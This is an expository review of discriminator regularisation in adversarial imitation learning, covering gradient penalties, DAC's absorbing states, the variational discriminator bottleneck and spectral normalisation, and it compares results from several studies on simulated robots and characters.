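The penalty makes GAIL's reward about 90 times steeper at the learner's mean. It also makes the discriminator less confident, but accuracy remains 97.7% because $x$ and $4x$ always have the same sign. This is another reason not to judge saturation by accuracy.

The benefit of a slope limit depends on the scale and number of the discriminator's inputs. In Hopper, the discriminator has 14 inputs (11 for the state and 3 for the action). If expert and learner differ by one unit in each, they are about 3.7 units apart, and a slope limit of 1 keeps the learner's $D$ at about 0.13 or above when the logits are centred on zero. For a simulated humanoid with 393 inputs, the same difference in each puts them about 20 units apart. The same limit then allows $D$ to fall to about 0.00005, so the discriminator can saturate without violating it.

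Limiting the discriminator's slope also doesn't make it respond most to the differences that matter. Suppose the learner's distribution is the expert's shifted by 2 units along an irrelevant trait and by 0.5 along a dimension of quality. The best Wasserstein critic has a slope of 0.97 along the trait and 0.24 along quality. It ranks learner samples correctly if they all share the same value of the trait. But if the trait varies, one unit of it changes the reward four times as much as one unit of quality.

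### Penalising the probability or the logit

The penalty can apply to either $D$ or $f$, and the choice matters because

$$\nabla D = D(1-D)\,\nabla f$$

When $D$ is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is tiny even if the logit is steep. In the bell-curve example without a limit, the slope of $D$ is $4D(1-D)$, which has a maximum of 1 at $x=0$. A one-sided penalty on $D$ with a threshold of 1 would therefore leave this saturated discriminator unchanged. A two-sided penalty would change it, but partly by increasing the slope where $D$ is flat.

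A slope limit of 1 on $D$ mainly rules out narrow spikes, because $D$ then needs at least one unit of distance to rise from 0 to 1. With the same limit on the logit, $D$ can rise by only about 0.24 over one unit, for example from 0.38 to 0.62. Limiting the logit also keeps the slopes of all three common rewards at or below 1, whereas limiting $D$ allows $-\log(1-D)$ a slope of up to $1/(1-D)$, which is 100 at $D=0.99$. A "gradient penalty" reported for a classifier may therefore refer to either of these two quite different constraints.

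### Discriminator-Actor-Critic

Kostrikov and colleagues added the penalty to a cross-entropy discriminator in their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). Unlike GAIL, DAC keeps its samples in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on random draws from it. DAC recomputes the reward for each transition it draws, using the latest discriminator.

The policy update also differs from GAIL's. DAC uses TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains value networks to estimate the discounted return $Q(s,a)$ and adjusts the policy's actions in the direction that raises $Q$. Since $Q$ is estimated from the discriminator's rewards, the discriminator's slope affects the policy indirectly, whereas GAIL's policy update uses only the values of the rewards.

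Training on the buffer changes the discriminator's ideal logit to the log-ratio of the expert's density to the buffer's, which mixes the densities of all the policies so far. If the current policy matches the expert but supplies only a tenth of the buffer, and the other samples lie elsewhere, the ideal logit on that policy's samples is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ instead of zero. Weighting each buffer sample by the ratio of its density under the current policy to its density in the buffer would correct this. Kostrikov and colleagues omitted the weights because they are hard to estimate and can make the updates noisy, and found that DAC worked well without them.

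Kostrikov et al. tested discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) on simulated robots with four demonstrations per task, keeping every twentieth step of each. DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL on average, and it outperformed GAIL on every task within the first million steps. The researchers included a gradient penalty because a discriminator trained on replayed data can easily overfit. But they did not report runs without it, so these results don't show that the penalty reduced the number of steps. Reusing samples should lead to many fewer steps even without the penalty.

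### Why an agent may end its episode early

DAC also addresses AIRL's bias towards ending episodes early. Rewards are negative at the start of training, while the steps after an episode ends implicitly earn zero, so the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode.

Suppose the reward is −8 at every step, the typical learner logit in the unrestricted bell-curve example, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A walking robot that stays upright for 1,000 steps has a return of about −800, while one that falls after 10 steps has a return of about −76. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour falling. A slope limit of 1 raises the reward to −2 per step and the two returns to about −200 and −19. Falling still has a much higher return, so a gradient penalty reduces this bias but does not remove it.

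Kostrikov and colleagues removed the implicit zero reward after termination by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns this state's reward as it does for any other state. If that reward is also −2, the robot that falls after 10 steps keeps losing 2 per step and ends at −200, the same as the robot that stays up. If no demonstration contains a fall, the discriminator can learn to give the absorbing state an even lower reward. If the expert ends its episodes by reaching a goal, the demonstrations include the absorbing state, and reaching it can earn a high reward.

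The opposite bias can make a useless discriminator look good. On Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the agent earned 0.69 for each step it stayed upright and reached a true score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, without any demonstrations. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the same reward function failed completely on simulated arm tasks that require the agent to finish quickly, whereas DAC learned them.

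### Whether imitation needs a Lipschitz reward

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) make a stronger claim for the gradient penalty in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They argue that off-policy GAIL works only if the learned reward is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near each relevant sample.

Their explanation is that the discriminator overfits, memorising the expert's samples and producing narrow peaks in the reward around them. An off-policy method usually trains its value network by bootstrapping, fitting $Q$ at one step to the reward plus the network's own estimate at a later step. Peaks in the reward then become peaks in $Q$, and the policy overfits to them because it follows the slope of $Q$. Averaging over whole episodes, as on-policy methods often do, would smooth out these peaks.

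Blondé and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on six simulated robot tasks, usually with ten demonstrations of about 50 steps each. Their method resembles DAC and penalises the gradient of $D$. Without the penalty, agents collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly, and combining it with label smoothing helped considerably, but scores remained far below the expert's. With the penalty, agents came close to expert performance, and adding label smoothing improved scores only slightly further. The penalty made a large difference on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

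A one-sided penalty worked about as well as the two-sided one, so the benefit appears to come from the upper limit on the slope. This fits their account of narrow peaks, since limiting the slope of $D$ mainly prevents such peaks. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ also did far better than the logit in their tests, though by a smaller margin on the one task that cannot end early. This reward's bias towards survival suits tasks in which falling ends the episode, so the comparison doesn't show which formula works better under saturation.

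Normalising the returns did not work as a substitute for the penalty. Blondé and colleagues tried two methods that rescale values using running statistics. Neither improved on the baseline, and both did significantly worse on Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The researchers suggest that the statistics included outdated rewards from earlier discriminators. GRPO avoids this particular problem because it computes a new mean and standard deviation for each group.

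Their theory concerns how the slope of the reward affects the slope of $Q$. A simplified version assumes a deterministic environment and policy. Let the reward have a slope of at most $\delta$, and suppose a small change in the current state and action grows by a factor of at most $c$ at each step. The reward $k$ steps later can then change by at most $\delta c^k$ per unit of the original change, so the slope of $Q$ is at most

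$$\delta\,(1 + \gamma c + \gamma^2c^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma c} \qquad\text{if } \gamma c < 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$, the limit is $100\delta$. With $c = 1.02$, the terms grow, and over 1,000 steps the limit is about 1.75 million times $\delta$. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations". A smooth reward therefore helps to keep $Q$ smooth but cannot guarantee it in an environment where small differences grow quickly, as they may when a robot is about to fall. The argument gives only an upper limit on the slope of $Q$, so it does not prove that a smooth reward is necessary, and the evidence for that is empirical.

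The case for the gradient penalty does not extend to all adversarial imitation. When Blondé and colleagues repeated the ablation with on-policy GAIL, agents reached peak performance without the penalty. Removing it made them reach that peak sooner on Ant and HalfCheetah, but later on Hopper, Walker2d and especially Humanoid. The contrast with off-policy training supports their view that bootstrapping makes a spiky reward harmful, though replayed data may also contribute. They limit their claim about off-policy training to their own experimental set-up, where each run lasted 12 or 48 hours.

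The failure of spectral normalisation is harder to reconcile with the title of their paper. Spectral normalisation also bounds how fast the discriminator's output can change, so if a Lipschitz bound were enough, it should have worked. The size of the bound, where it applies and how it affects optimisation may all matter, and the ablation does not separate these factors.

Orsini and colleagues' larger study found that ordinary regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often work as well as a gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues reply that these methods also encourage a smaller Lipschitz constant, though less directly. That is plausible, but it considerably weakens the claim that an off-policy discriminator needs a gradient penalty. If dropout and weight decay count as ways of making the reward Lipschitz, the evidence shows only that the discriminator needs some form of regularisation.

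## The variational discriminator bottleneck in motion imitation

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much information about each sample the discriminator can use, whereas a gradient penalty limits how steeply its output can change. Their method adds noise inside the discriminator and adjusts the strength of that noise during training. They tested it mainly on simulated characters that imitate recorded human movements.

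### Noise on the input

A simpler remedy, instance noise, adds random noise to every expert and policy sample before it reaches the discriminator. *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* (2016) proposed it for GANs, as did Arjovsky and Bottou. Gaussian noise gives both distributions some density everywhere, so they overlap even if the original samples never did. The ideal logit is then finite at every point and unique, whereas many classifiers can separate two distributions with a wide gap between them. The noise does not change the end point of training, because if policy and expert match, their noisy versions match too and the ideal $D$ is still 0.5.

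In the bell-curve example, noise with variance $v$ widens both curves to variance $1+v$, and the ideal logit becomes

$$f(x) = \frac{2mx}{1+v}$$

With $m=2$ and $v=3$, the logit falls from $4x$ to $x$. A clean sample at the learner's mean now has $D \approx 0.12$ instead of 0.0003. An exact slope limit of 1 also gave $f(x)=x$, but only because of the numbers chosen here. At other distances the two remedies differ:

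| $m$ | No remedy | Slope limit of 1 | Noise with variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.5x$ | $0.5x$ | $0.125x$ |
| 2 | $4x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| 3 | $6x$ | $x$ | $1.5x$ |
| 20 | $40x$ | $x$ | $10x$ |

When the policy is already close to the expert, the slope limit doesn't change the logit, while the noise blurs an already small difference. The noise barely helps when the two are far apart, since the logit at the learner's mean is still −200 at $m=20$. The right amount of noise therefore changes as the policy improves, and Peng and colleagues designed their bottleneck to adjust it automatically.

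### A noisy code with limited information

The variational discriminator bottleneck (VDB) splits the discriminator into an encoder and a classifier:

1. The encoder $E$ maps the input $x$ to a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance for each dimension of a code $z$.
2. The program draws $z$ at random from the normal distribution with that mean and those variances.
3. The classifier, a single linear unit followed by a sigmoid, computes $D(z)$ from the code alone.
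4. A Kullback-Leibler (KL) term measures how far the code's distribution is from a standard normal $r(z)$, which is the same for every input.

For one sample, this term is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = \tfrac12 \sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\big)$$

It is zero when the encoder ignores $x$ and outputs pure standard noise. It grows when the encoder moves the mean away from zero or shrinks the noise, the two ways of making the code more informative. Averaged over samples, it is an upper bound on the mutual information between input and code, so capping the average caps the information. The discriminator solves

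$$\min_{D,E}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[-\log D(z)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[-\log(1-D(z))] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(E(z|x)\,\|\,r(z))\big] \le I_c$$

where the average in the constraint runs over an equal mixture of expert and policy samples, and $I_c$ is the chosen limit.

To enforce the limit, Peng and colleagues add $\beta\,(\text{average KL} - I_c)$ to the loss. After each gradient step on the encoder and classifier, they update the multiplier:

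$$\beta \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \beta + \alpha_\beta\,(\text{average KL} - I_c)\big)$$

$\beta$ rises when the code carries more information than the limit allows, strengthening the penalty, and falls when it carries less, stopping at zero. With the paper's step size of $\alpha_\beta = 10^{-5}$, the adjustment is slow. When the average KL is 1 above the limit, raising $\beta$ by 0.1 takes 10,000 updates.

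Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes 1 bit of information, so Peng and colleagues recommend a limit below 1. The formula above uses natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is about 0.69, so a limit of 0.9 would not rule out perfect separation. They used 0.5 for all the motion tasks.

Suppose the code has one dimension with noise variance 1, and the encoder gives every expert sample the mean $+a$ and every learner sample $-a$. The KL term is $a^2/2$, so a limit of 0.5 allows $a=1$. The best classifier then has the logit $2z$ and labels 84% of the noisy codes correctly. An encoder that also reduces its noise variance to about 0.37 could raise this to about 90%. These results don't depend on the distance between the original inputs, which is the advantage over input noise. If the limit of 0.5 holds for every sample, no mean can be more than 1 unit from the origin, so any two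 means are at most 2 units apart.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the gradient reaching an image generator has coefficients with a positive lower bound. Their theorem assumes an ideal discriminator and a KL limit that holds for each sample, but training enforces the limit only on average. A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't use this gradient, so the case for the bottleneck in imitation rests on distribution overlap and the experiments.

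### Learning a skill from one motion clip

The imitation version, variational adversarial imitation learning (VAIL), uses GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$. It computes $D$ at the mean $\mu(s)$, so the reward itself has no added noise.

Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom on five skills. Each policy learned from a single motion-capture clip, equivalent to about 100 samples. The clips contain no actions, so the discriminator took only states as input. They measured error as the average difference in joint rotation between character and clip, in radians, over episodes of up to 20 seconds. If the character's torso touched the ground, every remaining step counted as an error of $\pi$, so these averages depend heavily on how often the character fell.

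| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL, noise on input | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| GAIL, noise in last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| GAIL, gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL, gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
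| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the five skills, the error was 0.83 for GAIL, 0.57 with a gradient penalty, 0.33 with the bottleneck and 0.27 with both. The penalty in these runs pushed the discriminator's gradient towards zero only at expert samples. The hand-designed reward still had the lowest average error, at 0.20. It comes from an earlier method, DeepMimic, and scores the character at each step on how close it stays to the clip.

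Each result comes from only three random seeds. The bottleneck's lead over the gradient penalty is well outside the spread between seeds on the cartwheel and the spin kick, but it has no lead on running, the easiest skill. On the backflip, VAIL's 0.36 had a standard deviation of 0.13, so it is hard to distinguish from input noise's 0.42. Adding the gradient penalty to VAIL greatly improved the dance but may have hurt the backflip.

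The discriminator's architecture also contributed. In every adversarial method in the table, the discriminator's weights change with a phase variable that tracks progress through the clip from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues reimplemented an older adversarial method with a conventional discriminator, which scored 1.33 on the backflip and 1.82 on the spin kick, much worse than even their plain GAIL. When they removed the phase variable from VAIL, its performance fell sharply on the complex skills.

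On the dance, GAIL's discriminator soon separated the policy's samples from the demonstrations almost perfectly, even with noise added to its input. A noisy encoder without the KL limit slowed this down, but accuracy still became nearly perfect, since a network can learn internal values large enough to make the noise negligible. With the limit, accuracy settled at around 80%, close to the 84% in the one-dimensional example.

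In a harder test, a two-dimensional character had to learn to run from video frames of 64 by 64 pixels. VAIL succeeded, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences both failed. The video was a rendering of a reference motion rather than footage of a real runner, however, so the test provides little evidence about the irrelevant visual differences that made GAIL fail in Żołna and colleagues' experiments. Peng and colleagues expect a bottleneck to make the discriminator ignore irrelevant cues, but under the training loss, a cue is relevant if it helps to distinguish the expert's data from the agent's. A difference in gripper colour does help, and encoding it takes very little information.

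### Transferring a learned reward

Peng and colleagues also built VAIRL, which adds noisy encoders to both parts of AIRL's reward network (the reward term and the correction for the next state). Each method learned a reward in one maze, and a new policy then trained on that reward in a mirror image of the maze. The C-maze came from Fu and colleagues' work, and the S-maze was larger and had an extra wall. The table gives the new policy's average true return over five runs, with the standard deviation.

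| Method | C-maze | S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| AIRL, gradient penalty | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| VAIRL, KL limit off | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| VAIRL | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| VAIRL, gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the C-maze, a gradient penalty alone did as well as the penalty and bottleneck together. In the S-maze, the penalty alone achieved nothing, but the combination matched the expert. It is less clear how much of this is due to the information limit. With the limit off, the noisy encoder already raised the S-maze return from about zero to 62. Turning the limit on raised it to 74, a small gain compared with the variation between runs. The C-maze gives better evidence for the limit, since turning it off lowered the return from −10.0 to −25.5. Peng and colleagues used a limit of 0.5 in the C-maze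 and 0.05 in the S-maze, so the right value depends on the task.

### Too little information

A limit that is too tight hides differences the policy needs to learn from. Peng and colleagues compared fixed values of $\beta$ with the adaptive update. A very small $\beta$ gave the same performance as GAIL. A large $\beta$ sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy, and the adaptive version did best overall. This pattern makes sense if coarse feedback is enough early in training, while a policy that can already roughly perform the movement needs feedback on small errors.

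The KL term can also remove differences between the learner's samples, because it penalizes all variation in the code's means, including variation within one class. An example is the bell curves with $m=2$, a one-dimensional code with noise variance 1 and a KL limit of 0.5. An encoder whose mean is proportional to $x$ preserves the order of the learner's samples, and the best classifier labels 79% of the noisy codes correctly. If the encoder outputs only the sign of $x$, the best classifier reaches 83%. The discriminator's loss is lower with the second encoder, which gives nearly all of the learner's samples the same code and so the same reward. VAIL's results suggest that real training does not go this far, but an accuracy near 80% is not enough to rule it out.

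Other ways of weakening the discriminator have a similar drawback. The character-animation method in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* uses an ensemble of discriminators, which reduces overfitting early in training and eases the vanishing-reward problem. However, an ensemble of 64 discriminators missed small errors in the character's pose.

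*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL agent for a table game played with a peg and a ball. The discriminator had no bottleneck, but other measures, including freezing it at times, kept its accuracy between 55% and 60%. Training was stable, but the agent still played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, and its logit fell steadily as the distance grew. This feature was sensible but not enough to teach the game. The discriminator may also have relied on the size of the actions to distinguish the expert from the agent.

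### Later use

The method's first author later used a different design in *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021). Peng and colleagues credit the bottleneck with much more realistic motion than earlier adversarial methods, but note that the 2018 system needed a phase variable to synchronise the policy with the clip, which limited each policy to one motion. AMP drops the phase variable so that it can learn from large collections of clips, and it stabilises the discriminator with a least-squares loss and a gradient penalty instead of the bottleneck. The phase variable is not part of the bottleneck, so the change in design doesn't show that the bottleneck failed.

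In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained VAIL on six Atari games with far less data. Each demonstration was the first 10% of what an expert did before losing its first life. VAIL beat the expert in one game and averaged 0.37 times the expert's score. Their method, which adds two exploration rewards to VAIL's reward, averaged 5.33 times the expert's score. It still averaged 4.71 times without VAIL's reward, so exploration accounted for most of the gain. VAIL performed poorly with these very short demonstrations, but the comparison included no plain GAIL agent, so it doesn't show whether the bottleneck helped or hurt.

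Some software still offers the bottleneck as an option. Unity's toolkit for training agents in its game engine leaves it off by default, and Unity suggests turning it on when imitation is unstable or fails to learn, though training then takes longer. In robotics, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *LocoMuJoCo*, provide GAIL, AMP and a DeepMimic-style method for whole-body control, but not VAIL. They describe MimicKit, a toolkit that Peng released in 2025, as combining DeepMimic, AMP and a third method called ADD. VAIL's absence from a toolkit means that its 2018 results have had less independent testing than those of GAIL or AMP, but it isn't evidence against the method.

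## Spectral normalisation and a large comparison of regularisers

Spectral normalisation limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights, without adding a term to its loss. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for image GANs, and imitation researchers soon adopted it. In Orsini and colleagues' comparison of seven regularisers, it performed best overall, but only slightly better than methods that set no explicit limit on the slope.

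### The largest singular value

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and then applies an activation function. The largest singular value of $W$ is the greatest factor by which the multiplication can lengthen a vector:

$$\sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\|Wh\|_2}{\|h\|_2}$$

Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so $\sigma(W)$ also limits how far the layer can push two inputs apart. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increase the distance between inputs. The factors for successive layers therefore multiply to give a bound for the whole network:

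$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\,\sigma(W_3)\,\|x-y\|_2$$

If three layers have norms of 5, 4 and 3, the bound is 60, and two samples 2 units apart can have logits up to 120 apart. Spectral normalisation replaces each $W$ with $W/\sigma(W)$, so all three norms and the bound become 1, and the logits of the same two samples can differ by at most 2. If those logits are centred on zero, $D$ on the learner's sample cannot fall below about 0.27.

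An exact calculation of $\sigma(W)$ at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector $u$ for each layer.
2. Compute $W^\top u$ and scale it to length 1, which gives $v$.
3. Compute $Wv$ and scale it to length 1, which gives a new $u$.
4. Take $u^\top W v$ as the estimate of $\sigma(W)$.

For a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, $\sigma(W)=3$. Starting from a $u$ with two equal coordinates, the first round gives an estimate of 2.86 and the second 2.998, because each round turns the vectors further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most. Weights change little between updates, so the algorithm keeps $u$ and needs only one round per update. The estimate never exceeds the true value, so dividing by it can leave a layer with a norm slightly above 1. In an image discriminator with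 seven convolutional layers, the norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05. Seven layers at 1.05 would have a combined bound of 1.41.

Applying spectral normalisation to an already trained discriminator would achieve little. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, dividing the layers' weights by 5, 4 and 3 divides every logit by exactly 60. The samples keep their order, and GRPO would compute the same advantages from the logits. Spectral normalisation helps during training. A learner sample with a logit of −8 has $D \approx 0.0003$, and the discriminator learns almost nothing more from it. At $-8/60$, $D$ is about 0.47 and the sample still contributes to learning.

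The bound depends only on a layer's largest singular value, so the layer can respond to many other directions as well. Clipping the weights or fixing the length of each row of the matrix tends to leave one dominant direction. Miyato and colleagues found that discriminators trained in those ways relied on a few features in their early layers, while spectral normalisation preserved more. Having more features should make a discriminator less likely to depend on a single trait, but the extra features may not be relevant to the task.

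### Compared with a gradient penalty

Spectral normalisation bounds the discriminator's slope everywhere, including at inputs the policy has not reached. A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes only at the points used to compute it, and those points move as the policy changes. Miyato and colleagues argue that this movement can destabilise the penalty. In their experiments, a Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty failed at high learning rates, while spectral normalisation kept working.

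However, the layer-by-layer bound can be much stricter than intended. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 5 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 4. Together they multiply by 5 and 4, so the maximum slope is 5, but the product of the norms is 20. Normalisation divides by this product, which reduces the maximum slope to 0.25. Training can realign the layers to use more of the permitted slope, but is not guaranteed to. A gradient penalty avoids this problem because it acts on the slope of the whole network. The product bound also assumes that each layer multiplies by a fixed matrix, so it does not cover the attention layers in language models.

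Spectral normalisation takes considerably less computation than the gradient penalty. Its power iteration uses two matrix-vector products per layer, whereas the penalty requires an extra forward and backward pass to compute the gradient, then differentiation through that gradient. On 48-by-48-pixel images, training with spectral normalisation took almost the same time as training with no regulariser.

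Spectral normalisation also produced good images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Inception score was 7.42 with spectral normalisation and 6.93 with a gradient penalty on the same cross-entropy loss. A Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty scored 6.68, and adding spectral normalisation raised this to 7.20, so the two methods can complement each other. With a larger network, the combination added only 0.05. These generators learn from the discriminator's gradient, which GAIL's policy update does not use, so the scores don't show which method suits imitation.

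### Why the scale of the inputs matters

Both methods limit the change in the logit per unit of input, so the choice of unit matters. If the expert's hand is 0.1 metres from the learner's, a slope limit of 1 lets the logits differ by at most 0.1, so the discriminator can barely distinguish the two positions. In millimetres, the same gap is 100 units and the logits can differ by up to 100, which is enough for the discriminator to saturate.

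The usual solution is to normalise each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This can cause trouble when the statistics come only from the demonstrations. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the demonstrations and the learner's average differs by 0.1, normalisation turns that difference into 10 units. The discriminator can then easily identify the learner from that coordinate, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

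Orsini and colleagues compared no input normalisation with normalisation using either fixed statistics from the demonstrations or running statistics from the policy's own experience. The choice often affected performance more than the reward formula or the reinforcement-learning algorithm did, and the best option varied from task to task. On some tasks, including the four-legged Ant, it also changed how the regularisers compared. A slope limit of 1 in one paper may therefore be far stricter or looser than the same limit in another.

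### Half a million trained agents

Orsini and colleagues built one configurable imitation agent with more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 versions of it. In five of their ten tasks, a simulated robot learns to move (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). In the other five, a simulated five-fingered hand learns to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The pen demonstrations came from a trained agent. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a person. They aimed for 11 demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step of each.

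The researchers first trained more than 120,000 agents, choosing each of 57 settings independently at random. They then removed clearly poor values and trained over 250,000 more agents, varying 43 settings. They evaluated every agent ten times during training and averaged the results, so agents that learned faster scored higher. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

They judged each regulariser by the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. Someone who tried about 13 random configurations would have roughly an even chance of reaching that level, since the chance that all 13 fall short is $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$. Testing each regulariser in many configurations protects against a result that holds for only one. This method also favours regularisers that need little tuning, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers gave each one its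 own best settings.

| Regulariser | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | Divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value | Best overall |
| Gradient penalty | Pushes the gradient's norm towards 0 or 1 | Slightly behind spectral normalisation |
| Dropout | Randomly sets inputs and hidden values to zero in training | About equal to the gradient penalty |
| Weight decay | Shrinks every weight slightly at each update | About equal to the gradient penalty |
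| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and learner samples, with blended labels | Behind spectral normalisation; not very sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate |
| PUGAIL | Assumes that some learner samples are as good as the expert's | Better than spectral normalisation on human demonstrations; benefits from a very low learning rate |
| Entropy bonus | Favours less confident outputs | Benefits from a very low learning rate |
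| None | | Excellent on the four easiest tasks; benefits from a very low learning rate |

The strong results for dropout and weight decay surprised the researchers, who had not seen either used in adversarial imitation. The best settings for both were much heavier than usual. Dropout removed 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden activations, and the weight-decay coefficient was 10, far above typical values in supervised learning.

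With otherwise well-tuned settings and 30 random seeds per curve, regularisers made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. They mattered more on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several regularisers usually performed about equally well. Blondé and colleagues' claim that off-policy imitation needs a gradient penalty rested mostly on the easier tasks and on a single configuration. Without any explicit regulariser, Orsini and colleagues' agents learned the tasks that both studies used. But an unregularised discriminator did best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the lowest in the main experiment, so the low learning rate may itself have acted as a regulariser.

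### Human demonstrations

Regularisation helped more on the two tasks with human demonstrations than on those with demonstrations from trained agents. Smaller discriminators with lower learning rates also worked better on these two tasks, which suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's quirks than to a trained agent's. On the door task, the discriminator even did better without the human's actions.

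Orsini and colleagues point to several differences in the data. People sometimes pause to think, so in some states the most likely action is to do nothing. The human demonstrators also decided when to stop, whereas the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The agent may therefore be unable to match the demonstrations exactly, and a discriminator could identify it by its timing alone.

The scores on these tasks measure success at the task more than similarity to the demonstrator. Some of the hammer demonstrations earned low returns and probably failed, and the best policy trained on them scored more than five times as high as the demonstrators, so it clearly did not copy them closely. PUGAIL's lead on only two human tasks is weak evidence that it suits human data in general, but the results show that a ranking from synthetic demonstrations may not hold for human ones.

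The study used the true task reward to choose its best settings, but people who use imitation learning often don't have that reward, which makes tuning difficult in practice. Spectral normalisation has an advantage here because it worked well with every layer's norm fixed at 1, so there was no regularisation strength to tune.

### A smaller comparison that reversed its advice

Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared whole imitation algorithms instead of regularisers, and their conclusion changed between versions. In the 2021 version, they used an on-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm and added a gradient penalty to every adversarial method. They still recommended non-adversarial methods, so the penalty was evidently not enough to make the adversarial ones the better choice in that set-up.

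For the peer-reviewed version, Arulkumaran and Lillrank rebuilt six algorithms on soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, and used a different simulator and a standard set of demonstrations. With equal tuning budgets, GAIL "with all of its improvements" performed consistently well across different amounts of data, and behavioural cloning remained strong when demonstrations were more plentiful. Too much changed at once to tell what reversed the advice. The comparison does suggest that the rest of the system can matter more than the regulariser, since changing the regulariser made little difference on the four easiest tasks in Orsini and colleagues' tuned runs.

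### A limit on slope, or any brake

Spectral normalisation came first, which suggests that a Lipschitz bound is what helps. The results for dropout, weight decay and low learning rates suggest instead that any way of restraining the discriminator will work, because none of these methods sets a limit on its slope. But they may flatten the discriminator indirectly, as Blondé and colleagues argue that dropout and weight decay do. With a learning rate of 0.00003, a weight-decay coefficient of 10 removes 0.03% of each weight at every update. A weight that received no other updates would halve in about 2,300 steps, so weight decay constantly pushes the layers' norms down. A very low learning rate also keeps the weights close to their small starting values.

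The entropy bonus and PUGAIL give a better indication because they change only the loss. They can limit the discriminator's confidence without limiting its slope. For example, a logit that jumps from −1 to 1 across a gap of 0.01 has a slope of 200, yet $D$ stays between 0.27 and 0.73. A discriminator with a limited slope can also still saturate when the samples are far apart. At ordinary learning rates, the two loss-based methods did worse than the methods that act inside the network, which suggests that lower confidence alone is not enough. The evidence is mild because lowering the learning rate improved both loss-based methods considerably, and PUGAIL did best on human data.

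Spectral normalisation barely helped in Blondé and colleagues' tests, which complicates the case for a Lipschitz bound. Different input scales or learning rates could explain why their results conflict with those of Orsini and colleagues, but neither study isolates these factors.

A clearer test would control confidence and slope separately:

1. Use Humanoid and the human door demonstrations, where regularisation makes a difference, and keep the reward formula and input normalisation fixed.
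2. Measure the gap between the average logits of held-out expert samples and fresh learner samples. Pause the discriminator's training whenever the gap exceeds a target, such as 4 in some runs and 16 in others.
3. In half the runs at each target, penalise slopes above 1. Leave the slope free in the other half, and record it near the learner's samples in all of them.
4. Repeat everything with an on-policy and an off-policy learner.

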